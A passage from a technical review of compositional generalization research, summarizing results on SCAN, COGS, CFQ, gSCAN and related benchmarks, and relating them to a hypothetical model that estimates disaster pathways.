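Even 43.6 per cent understates what the network could do, because exact match counted any route that differed from the standard one as wrong. On simple walking commands, the network reached the target 86.3 per cent of the time. Looking again after each action also raised accuracy on the length test from 2.1 to 84.4 per cent, without any change to the starting directions, but it didn't help with the adverbs.

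A disaster estimator could work through a pathway in the same way, starting with a drought, then supposing the supplier has failed, and then estimating the chance of water failure. Each step would look familiar even if the whole pathway was new. This is easy in gSCAN because its program always updates the scene correctly. An estimator without a reliable simulator would have to predict each new state itself, and its errors could accumulate.

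Ruis and Lake improved results on the adverb tests by dividing the network into modules for perception, navigation, interaction with objects, and manner of movement, and by adding 150 invented adverbs to the training data. They trained each module separately with correct inputs and outputs. With five examples of "cautiously", the modular network scored 80.0 per cent on test G, up from 1.1 per cent for the baseline. On H it scored 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 27 points between runs. With the extra adverbs, the undivided network scored 76.3 per cent on G but only 25.3 per cent on H.

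One of the extra adverbs accounted for almost the whole gain on G. It means turning right, left, left and right before each step, which is the mirror image of "cautiously". Ruis and Lake suggest that the system may have been copying its nearest known example. If so, a disaster estimator might do well on a held-out pathway only because the training data included a similar one.

Spilsbury and colleagues trained one network to write related commands for the current scene, a second to work out the actions for each, and a third to use these command-action pairs as demonstrations. For "pull while spinning", the demonstrations might include "push while spinning" and plain "pull". While training the third network, they kept shuffling which symbol stood for which action, so it had to infer the meanings from the demonstrations. It scored 80 per cent on H. The required pattern, four left turns followed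 by a pull, differs by one symbol from the familiar pattern for "push while spinning".

| Method | D. New direction | G. New adverb | H. Adverb and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSCAN baseline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Looking again after each action, with random starting directions | 43.6 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Modules and 150 extra adverbs | 0.0 | 80.0 (five examples) | 76.8 |
| Generated demonstrations | 3 | 0 | 80 |

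The demonstrations did not solve the other two tests, D (walking south-west) and G ("cautiously"). Spilsbury and colleagues calculated that only 6 per cent of the training data matched the pattern for walking south-west under any relabelling of the actions, and almost none matched the pattern for "cautiously". Poor demonstrations also contributed to the failure on D, where only 24 per cent of them were valid and correct. When a program that knew the right actions wrote the demonstrations, accuracy rose to 50 per cent on D but stayed at zero on G.

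*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports a system that scored 100 per cent on the first 1,000 examples of each of the eight tests, A to H. GPT-3, a language model, translates each command into logical facts, and a logic program works out the actions. But people wrote the program's rules, including how to spin and how to move south-west, so GPT-3 didn't have to learn from demonstrations what the hard tests had held out.

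## How variety in the training data changes the result

People chose the gaps in SCAN, COGS and gSCAN by hand: a verb, a grammatical position, a direction of travel. The gaps in CFQ, a dataset of questions and database queries, were chosen with a formula that measures how much the combinations in the test differ from those in training. For the networks of 2019, this difference predicted failure well. Later experiments changed the variety of the training data instead, and ordinary networks then did well on several tests that they had failed almost completely.

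### Choosing the split by formula

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated CFQ's 239,357 questions from 443 rules; SCAN has 38. A typical question asks whether someone's spouse produced a certain film. The network has to write a query that would find the answer in Freebase, a large database of facts. Placeholders such as "M0" replace the names, so the network doesn't need to know who anyone is. Keysers and colleagues also wrote each rule to behave the same way wherever it applies, so a part contributes the same thing in every combination.

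They call the rules *atoms* and combinations of rules *compounds*. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are equally common in both sets, but the compounds differ. A good test of new combinations should have both properties, and one formula measures them. If pₖ is the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test, the divergence is

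D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which gives training and test equal weight. For compounds, α is 0.1, so it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training than how often.

For example, take three compounds with frequencies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in training and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the test. The first contributes 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9, or about 0.125, to the sum. The second contributes 0.1, and the third contributes nothing because it never occurs in training. The sum is about 0.225, so the compound divergence is about 0.78, close to the missing compound's 80 per cent share of the test. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the divergence would be 0.60.

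Compound divergence can make a mechanism holdout look trivial. Suppose that in the invented world with 48 pathways, the training data cover 47 pathways equally, the test covers all 48 equally, and each whole pathway counts as one compound. The divergence is then only about 0.02, even though the test includes the held-out pathway. On a test of the held-out pathway alone, it would be 1. A designer who reports a divergence should therefore calculate it separately for the held-out cases.

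Keysers and colleagues built each split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one question at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences near their targets. Their hardest splits, called MCD (maximum compound divergence) splits, keep atom divergence at or below 0.02 and reach a compound divergence of about 0.70 on CFQ and 0.73 on SCAN. Splitting SCAN by output length gives a compound divergence of 0.44. The CFQ splits have about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The Universal Transformer is a variant of the Transformer.

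| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

All three networks still scored above 95 per cent on the random split of CFQ with a tenth of the training questions, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failures. On one of the MCD splits, the most common error was to leave out part of the query. For a question about someone who "executive produced and edited" several films, the best network's query left out "executive produced".

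Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate compound divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy on CFQ, while differences in length accounted for only 11 to 22 per cent. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the relationship also holds for networks designed for compositional generalization. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that most models that nearly solved SCAN's "jump" split scored below 10 per cent on its MCD splits. Swapping one verb for another isn't enough on the MCD splits, where a network may have to learn "twice" from commands like "jump left twice" and then apply it to "jump around left", a phrase it has met only with other endings.

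Keysers and colleagues tuned the networks' settings on a random split, arguing that tuning on questions from the same distribution as the hard test would leak information about it. But Csordás and colleagues later found that scores on familiar sentences are a poor guide to choosing settings. The pathways that a designer holds out for development should therefore have gaps that differ in kind from those in the final test.

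### More verbs in SCAN

In SCAN's "jump" split, a model has only three other verbs from which to learn how a verb behaves in longer commands. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar, and removed enough of the original commands to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs rose, the accuracy of ordinary Transformers and LSTMs climbed from near zero to almost perfect.

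The result wasn't specific to "jump". When the training data had 100 verbs in longer commands and ten verbs only in isolation, the best Transformer scored 94.5 per cent on 77,060 test commands. Transformers could also do well with only 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number, if these covered many verbs.

However, the added verbs had to appear in enough different commands. Patel and colleagues tried a skewed training set in which a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, three tenths had ten each, and the rest had one each. Networks did poorly on it, even though it had as many verbs as other sets on which they succeeded. Records of real accidents may be similarly skewed, with a few causes that recur constantly and many that appear once. If so, counting the causes would overstate how much a model could learn from the records.

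Patel and colleagues also looked into why extra verbs help. With more verbs in training, the numbers that represent "jump" moved closer to those for the other verbs, so the network was more likely to treat it like them. This is a correlation, and they left open what in training produces it.

Another experiment by Patel and colleagues helps explain why "turn left" had been so much easier than "jump". They returned to the original four verbs but changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, an action that occurs in many longer answers. "Jump" was as rare in training as before, yet a Transformer's accuracy became almost perfect, so the unfamiliar output had caused most of the difficulty. For the same reason, they distinguish their method from data augmentation such as GECA, which can put longer "jump" commands into the training set and so remove the gap the split was meant to test.

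A network can lose the benefits of varied training data when it is trained further. Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each and then trained it again on the original SCAN set. The network did very poorly on "jump" when the second round could change the whole network, but it was nearly perfect when that round could change only the layers that connect words and actions to the rest of the network. A disaster estimator that learned from many simulated worlds could likewise lose its ability to generalize if its developers then trained it on one narrow set of records.

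The number of examples still matters for some patterns. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, replaced parts of SCAN's commands with blanks, so that many commands shared one template. This raised a Transformer's accuracy to 47.8 per cent on "jump" and to about 20 per cent on "around right". They then kept every template but allowed at most ten examples of each, which left a little over a third of the data. Accuracy fell only to 40.7 per cent on "jump", but it fell by more than half on "around right", to 9.4 per cent.

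### More colours in CLEVR

Variety has a similar effect in image tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) built a version of CLEVR-CoGenT with up to 216 colours instead of eight. A Transformer receives an image and a written list of its objects with some properties blanked out, which it has to fill in. The split works as in CoGenT. The table shows percentage accuracy on cubes and cylinders.

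| Colours | Shape, familiar pairings | Shape, new pairings | Colour, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 50.5 |
| 27 | 96.9 | 1.5 | 67.5 |
| 64 | 96.9 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| 125 | 96.1 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| 216 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 |

Random guessing among three shapes would be right 33 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.6 per cent means the network had learned the training pairings as a strict rule.

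With eight colours, adding more training data slightly lowered accuracy on the shape of new pairings, from 2.1 per cent with an eighth of the training set to 0.6 per cent with all of it. With 216 colours, accuracy reached 81.0 per cent with a quarter of the training set. Smaller networks did no better with eight colours, which is evidence against the idea that variety works by exceeding a network's capacity to memorize.

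Adding colours could help both by giving networks more colours to learn from and by making an object's colour reveal less about its shape. del Río and colleagues separated these effects by keeping the number of colours fixed while changing how many of them cubes and cylinders shared. Accuracy was higher when colour revealed less about shape, but when it revealed about the same amount, networks trained with more colours still did better. Adding colours may also make the test itself easier, because with 216 colours, a held-out shade can be very close to one that cubes had in training.

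Two other changes to the training images helped only when there were enough colours. With 64 colours, restricting each image to three of them raised shape accuracy from 48.5 to 63.3 per cent, and randomly shifting the hues raised it to 63.8 per cent. With eight colours, neither change raised shape accuracy above 1 per cent. The restriction also lowered accuracy on the colour of new pairings, from 73.0 to 58.7 per cent with 64 colours.

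### New kinds of noun phrase

Extra verbs and colours are new primitives, but the hardest COGS cases involve whole phrases in new positions. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, by Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), applies the same idea to phrases. *Type diversity* is the number of different structures in the training data for items of the same category as the held-out one. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases with the same structure, while "a cat on a mat" has a different one. Adding a thousand new nouns would not increase the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding "a cat chasing a mouse" would.

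COGS has hundreds of nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase such as "a cat", and a phrase with a preposition. Moisio and colleagues propose that this imbalance, rather than a special weakness of Transformers, explains why new words were so much easier than new structures.

Wu and colleagues found that adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training data helped a Transformer handle subjects with prepositional phrases. They thought the added phrases helped because they introduced new word order and variable numbers. If so, the phrases should help just as much when they appear only as subjects, where the new order and numbers are needed. Moisio and colleagues began by testing this prediction.

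| Where the added phrases appear | Own symbol, accuracy in per cent | Same symbol as prepositional phrases, accuracy in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| Subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

When the added phrases had their own symbol, they helped only if they also appeared as objects, the position where the network had already learned prepositional phrases. Sharing a position is evidence that the two kinds of phrase belong to one category, so what is true of one should hold for the other. When the added phrases had the same symbol as prepositional phrases, also including them as objects made little difference.

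In the main experiment, Moisio and colleagues added one kind of variety after another to COGS. The held-out item was still a prepositional phrase in the subject, and the scoring ignored the order of terms. Each row of the table includes all the additions above it and shows the average of 12 training runs.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy, per cent | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
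| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 | 1.9 |

Two rows are controls. The additions made the training data about 60 per cent longer, so the first control adds the same amount of text by substituting words in the original sentences. Accuracy was 2.1 per cent without this text and 1.7 per cent with it. The second control adds new tenses, which vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. This raised accuracy by only four points, less than half the standard deviation between runs.

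Part of the last rise in accuracy, from 73.3 to 92.4 per cent, may come from the artificial phrases' close resemblance to the held-out structure. These phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is an invented word, and their logical form has the same shape as that of a prepositional phrase, with a different symbol. In gSCAN, an adverb that was the mirror image of "cautiously" had much the same effect. This concern applies less to the natural additions, which alone brought accuracy to about 70 per cent.

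### Words and structures under equal conditions

Moisio and colleagues made 120 variants of SCAN, with nearly equal amounts of training data, to compare variety in words directly with variety in structures. The variants differ in how many extra verbs, kinds of verb phrase and kinds of command they include. In each variant, one verb, one kind of verb phrase and one kind of command each appear in only one simple training example.

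| Level | Held-out item | Extra items of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Jump" | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Verb phrase | "Opposite", as in "run opposite left" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Command | A word that rearranges three verb phrases | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

At all three levels, small Transformers scored about 0 to 3 per cent with little type diversity and roughly 60 to 90 per cent with a lot of it. Structures were no harder than words in this experiment, but they were unusually similar to words because each held-out structure had its own signal word, such as "opposite". COGS has no such simple marker for a subject with a prepositional phrase.

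Adding variety at one level sometimes changed accuracy at another. With only ten extra verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent. With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent, because the training set stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each item. Accuracy on "opposite" stopped rising after 60 extra verb phrases. Moisio and colleagues suggest that the later additions helped less because their answers were longer than those for "opposite".

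On SLOG, the successor to COGS, the gains were smaller. Moisio and colleagues left out four of its 17 cases, one that Transformers already solved and three that needed variable names absent from training. Average accuracy on the other 13 rose from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent, mostly because of more varied noun phrases. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 80 per cent on nouns with one phrase nested in the middle of another at a depth that training had skipped, but it reached only 1.8 per cent on subjects with relative clauses.

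Some of the improvement came from the format of the answers. For questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the correct answer contains one question mark, which stands for the missing person. Networks wrote more than one in 63.2 per cent of cases when the terms in the answer followed the order of the words in the question, and in 18.1 per cent when the term for the jacket came earlier.

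Even the best results were below 100 per cent, including 94.5 per cent on ten verbs, 90.0 per cent with 216 colours and 92.4 per cent in COGS. Moisio and colleagues note that accuracy usually levels off before it is perfect, and don't claim that more variety would produce human-level generalization. The remaining errors suggest that variety gives networks a strong tendency to treat similar items alike, but not a rule they always follow.

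### Distance and support

These results seem to contradict those from CFQ, where Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Across the SCAN variants, Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence (average correlations between 0.89 and 0.96).

This is because the two studies changed different things. In CFQ, a higher divergence mostly meant that more of the test's combinations were missing from training. In the SCAN variants, the test stayed the same, and the verbs and phrases added to the training data raised the divergence by making the combinations shared with the test a smaller share of that data. These additions also helped the network by giving it more examples of how items of the same type behave.

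A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contain two compounds in equal shares. Each makes up a quarter of the test, and the other half of the test consists of compounds absent from training. The compound divergence is 0.46. If added verbs then take up nine-tenths of the training data, the share of each original compound in that data falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the divergence rises to 0.57, even though still only half of the test is new.

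The extra verbs raise the atom divergence even more. If the atoms in training and test matched exactly at first, and new atoms then took up nine-tenths of the training data, the atom divergence would rise from 0 to 0.68, far above the limit of 0.02 in CFQ's main experiments. The positive correlation therefore arose under different conditions and doesn't overturn the result on CFQ. But it counts against the broader suggestion by Keysers and colleagues that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of generalizing to new combinations. Readers can't tell from a single divergence value whether a test is far from its training data or the training data are simply varied.

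A mechanism holdout needs separate figures for distance and support. Distance depends on which links and pathways are missing. Support depends on how many other causes behave like the held-out one and in how many settings they appear. In the invented world, three triggers besides drought can cause the shared supplier to fail, which matches the number of verbs that supported "jump" in the original SCAN. If a model fails there, the small number of triggers may be the reason. The designer could test this by making worlds with 4, 10, 30 and 100 triggers, keeping the missing pathway and the amount of data the same, and comparing the model's estimates.

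### Variety across whole tasks

The experiments above add variety to a single language or a single kind of image. In 2023, Lake and Baroni varied the language itself, with a method they call *meta-learning for compositionality*. In each training episode, an ordinary Transformer receives a few study examples from a new, randomly generated grammar, such as the meanings of "skip" and "jump twice". It then has to carry out a command such as "skip twice", a combination the examples didn't include. Because meanings change between episodes, the network can't rely on memorizing them and has to work them out from the examples. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it learns each new language only from the examples in its input.

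Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples in an invented language, then tested them on ten new instructions. People answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks was always right when it gave the answer it rated most probable, and right 82.4 per cent of the time when its answers were sampled from the probabilities it assigned. When the correct answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the network's sampled answers 77.8 per cent. The network matched people this closely partly because its training deliberately included human-like errors at about the rate people made them.

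Training on different tasks isn't enough unless the tasks require new combinations. Lake and Baroni trained another version of the network on episodes in which the command always repeated a study example, so the network only had to copy. This version scored −1,586 at predicting people's answers, compared with −358 for the full method and −1,927 for random guessing. The scale is logarithmic, and scores closer to zero are better.

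For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni varied the training data by repeatedly shuffling word meanings, as the earlier Meta seq2seq system had done for SCAN. Error rates fell below 1 per cent on tests of new words and new word combinations. These tests did not include new sentence structures, the part of COGS that had been hardest for ordinary networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas objected that the network struggled with rules slightly outside its training range, which also suggests that it generalizes only across the kinds of task that its training varied.

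*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids some of this difficulty by giving the network less to do. A small Transformer, with 1.19 million parameters, trains on an endless stream of random grammars. It receives each grammar's rules and their order of priority, and learns to carry out one step at a time. A conventional program stores the result of each step, puts a single symbol in its place and returns the shortened command to the network. The system scored above 99 per cent on every SCAN split without training on SCAN commands. But a separate component first has to extract SCAN's rules from examples, and accuracy depends heavily on how well it does so.

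*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* likewise reports that a network can learn from varied tasks how to combine new items in its input, even where ordinary training on a single task fails. Large language models show the same ability without being trained on a specially designed series of tasks. One possible explanation is that training on a large variety of text has a similar effect, because some passages can only be predicted by combining ideas introduced earlier in them.

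A disaster estimator could train in a similar way, on thousands of simulated worlds with different mechanisms and probabilities. In each world, it would be given a record of past events and estimate the probability of a pathway missing from that record. The training would have to penalize it for treating every missing pathway as impossible. This could teach it to combine the links it finds in a new world's record, but it would still need enough evidence in that record to estimate each link's strength.

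## What larger and pretrained models did on the same tests

From 2020 onwards, researchers ran SCAN, COGS and CFQ on models pretrained on ordinary text. Scores rose steeply on tests that replace one word with another, but much less on tests that require a new structure or a longer answer. Pretraining also weakened the tests, because web text contains many of the words and structures that the benchmarks had held out.

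### Fine-tuning T5

Google pretrained T5 by removing stretches of words from web pages and training the model to fill them in. T5 comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned all five on SCAN and CFQ. They also trained the smallest from random parameters to measure what pretraining added. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

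| Model | "Jump" | "Around right" | SCAN length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest T5, no pretraining | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Smallest T5 | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Second smallest | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| Largest | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps mainly by giving similar words similar internal representations. Unlike Lake and Baroni's network, a model pretrained on English probably represents "jump" much like the other verbs from the start. This would also explain why pretraining helped less on "around right", where the model has to extend the pattern of a whole phrase.

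On the length split, pretraining lowered accuracy, and the largest model did worst. Most of the test commands in this split require a new phrase as well as a longer answer. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase such as "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so it can't occur in training data that stop at 22. About 80 per cent of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. On CFQ, pretraining helped only at lengths that occurred in training.

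Part of the difficulty on CFQ comes from the query language. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four separate clauses, one for each pair of director and film. Furrer and colleagues had the largest T5 write a single grouped clause and used a program to expand it. Average accuracy rose only from 40.9 to 42.1 per cent, well within the margin of error.

### Size under fine-tuning and prompting

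*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared the five T5 models and three versions of PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. It used the models in three ways. Fine-tuning trains the whole network. Prompt tuning leaves the network fixed and trains only a small set of numbers added to its input. In-context learning trains nothing and puts solved examples in the prompt.

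Except on CFQ, larger fine-tuned models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Kim and Linzen likewise found that a Transformer five times larger had a lower average on COGS. Prompt tuning benefited more from size and sometimes beat fine-tuning. In-context learning improved consistently with size, but the largest PaLM still usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models.

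One example shows how a larger model can do worse. The request was "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", and the training data had few examples that combined calendar events with facts about who works with whom. The smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members and invited them. The largest T5 created an event titled "Team Meeting", fitting the whole request into the kind of answer it had learned best.

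Qiu and colleagues found the same tendency in questions about geography. For "what river flows through m0", where "m0" stands for a place, the largest T5 output the symbol for "located in" instead of "flows through". In the training answers, "river" came before "located in" 51 times and before "flows through" 4 times. In 72 per cent of this model's errors on the split, the three-symbol sequence it output was more frequent in training than the correct one. A disaster estimator fine-tuned on a simulated record could likewise replace a rare route with the most common one that resembles it.

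In-context learning had different problems. With examples chosen for their similarity to the test question, the largest PaLM scored up to 65.0 per cent on new combinations in COGS and 8.0 per cent on CFQ's MCD splits. When the method for choosing examples could use the correct answer, the scores rose to 69.0 and 21.7. Many of the COGS errors were in notation: PaLM often confused the ways of writing "a boy", "the boy" and "James", which lowered its score by 29 percentage points, although its prompts included many examples of each.

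More benchmark data help too, but *-CFQ* reports that new combinations remained difficult at every training size it tried.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) solved SCAN's length split by changing how they prompted code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, without training it on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they first have the model split a command into simpler ones, then have it solve these in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next.

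For "look around right thrice and walk", the steps are as follows.

| Step | Command | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look right | RTURN LOOK |
| 2 | look around right | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 |
| 3 | look around right thrice | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 |
| 4 | walk | WALK |
| 5 | the whole command | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3, then WALK |

The full answer has 25 actions, but at each step the model makes only one small addition to an answer already in its prompt. It also writes "× 3" instead of repeating the actions, and a program expands the result. The program isn't essential, since the model could do the expansion itself with 99.7 per cent accuracy after a few examples.

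Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7 per cent on the length split, and Zhou and colleagues report the same success rate on the other splits. Of the 3,920 length commands, 13 failed. The model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around" in six of them and treated "after" as "and" in the other seven. Two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0 and 60.7 per cent, so the method's accuracy also depended on the model.

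Zhou and colleagues wrote much of the composition into the prompt. Eight worked examples showed how to split commands, and 14 more, chosen to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, showed how to turn commands into actions. Each of the 14 spelled out how to build the answer from the answers for its parts. In effect, the prompt contained SCAN's grammar. One of the splitting examples was "look around right thrice and walk", which contains the kind of phrase that the length split keeps out of training. Although this example didn't show which actions to perform, it showed how to divide the phrase, which was most of the difficulty.

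A comparison in the same experiment supports this. Zhou and colleagues also tested *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gives a model examples with their reasoning written out. With the same 14 examples, but not the eight others on splitting commands, the model scored 16.2 per cent. It could carry out the individual steps but rarely arranged them correctly without examples of how to split commands.

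The method helped less on problems that are harder to split. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy only from 60.9 to 62.4 per cent, and from 39.1 to 45.2 per cent on those with at least five steps. Nearly every problem it failed on became solvable once a person split it correctly. Zhou and colleagues also found that a prompt for splitting one kind of problem usually doesn't work for another.

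Small errors can also accumulate even when the model follows the right steps. In another test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94.0 per cent on four-word lists to 74.0 per cent on twelve-word lists, mostly because the model dropped or added a letter when it extended an earlier answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell further, from 84.2 to 31.8 per cent.

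CFQ's questions are less regular than SCAN's commands, and its vocabulary is too large for one short prompt to cover. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) therefore had the model analyse the grammar of each question, then used the analysis to select relevant examples. The method scored about 95 per cent on the MCD splits, using examples from only 1 per cent of the training data. People still designed the grammatical analysis, but the model applied it to questions nobody had broken into parts beforehand.

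A prompt for a disaster estimator could supply the same kind of help. Suppose the prompt has the model go from trigger to spread to end state and multiply the probabilities of the links. An answer near 0.0002 for the held-out pathway would then show that the model can estimate known links and multiply them, but not that it could have thought of the pathway on its own.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in 2026

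The models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned in 2026 did far better on CFQ than T5 had, but they still failed on most of SCAN's length split. Fu and Liu then added reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each training example, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. One scoring rule rewarded only fully correct answers, and another also gave credit for using the right symbols and pattern. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better result from the two scoring rules in each case.

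| Model and training | SCAN length | COGS | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 11.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 23.4 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 18.4 | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 83.2 | 80.8 |

Both models are smaller than the largest T5, which scored 40.9 per cent on CFQ, so the number of parameters can't explain the improvement. Furrer and colleagues had suggested that pretraining on a query language might help, and newer models train on much more computer code than T5 did. Their training data may also have included CFQ itself, which has been public since 2019.

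The COGS scores may include no success on new structures, even though they look high. A model can score 86 per cent by getting only the lexical cases right, and all of these scores are below that.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made correct answers more likely without adding many new ones. When Fu and Liu sampled one answer to each length command, Llama scored 11.0 per cent after fine-tuning alone and 23.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. When they sampled ten answers and counted a success if any was correct, the scores were 23.8 and 24.4 per cent. Neither version produced a correct answer in ten attempts for about three-quarters of the commands.

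Many of the wrong answers were close to correct. After reinforcement learning, Llama's answers had the correct pattern of repeated and changing actions at an average of 92 per cent of positions, but only 23 per cent of the answers were completely correct.

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) used a purpose-built benchmark to test whether language models could build complex database queries from simpler ones. For example, a model might receive two questions with their queries, one asking for the spouse of Michelle Obama who is a parent of Malia Obama, and the other for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child. It then has to write the query for the spouse of Robinson's child who is a parent of Malia Obama. All the parts of the new query appear in the two it was given.

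Schmidt and colleagues made three versions, in which the examples covered parts with up to 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the links in the full question. They scored the queries with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing results. Scores fell from 0.45 to 0.26 to 0.09 as the examples became simpler relative to the test. On the easiest version, no score exceeded 0.57 even when the input contained every part of the answer. Not knowing the parts can't explain that result, though unfamiliarity with the format may have contributed.

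None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models or the 2025 language models tested. The low scores on SCAN's length split, for instance, come from fine-tuning two small models, and a frontier model could score higher.

### When scale does help

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, controlled which combinations the training data covered and found that larger networks can generalize compositionally rather than simply memorize more, despite what the flat results under fine-tuning might suggest. They used basic networks with no parts designed for composition, and built families of tasks from a fixed set of *modules*, which correspond to primitives.

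In the main family, each module k is a grid of numbers Θₖ. A task selects up to K of the M modules and gives each a strength zₖ between 0.5 and 1. The right output for an input x is then

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x),

where the sum covers the selected modules, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final grid that all tasks share. With 16 modules, up to three per task and six possible strengths, there are about 125,000 tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and the test uses tasks missing from training.

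With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on new tasks. With 16 modules, their predictions were almost perfect when the description listed the modules directly or in a sentence, and nearly as good when it was scrambled or consisted only of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The capacity needed to memorize the tasks separately grows exponentially with the number of modules each task combines, so the general solution becomes much simpler than the memorized one as the family grows. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the general solution, but networks often favour simple solutions, which may explain why training found it in the experiments.

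Scale didn't help when modules were missing from the training tasks, because a network can't learn a module that never appears. Nor did it help when the modules fell into groups that were never combined with each other, because several different sets of modules would then fit the training data equally well. A few very common modules did no harm, but accuracy dropped noticeably on tasks with modules that were rare in training. This drop matters for disaster estimation because the links that lead to catastrophes may have the fewest examples in the record.

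These findings help explain why size helped fine-tuned models so little on SCAN and COGS. Making a network larger doesn't add the missing combinations to a narrow training set. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, similarly concluded that for images, the diversity of the data mattered rather than the mere amount. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* also offers variety as an alternative explanation to scale for why large language models handle new structures.

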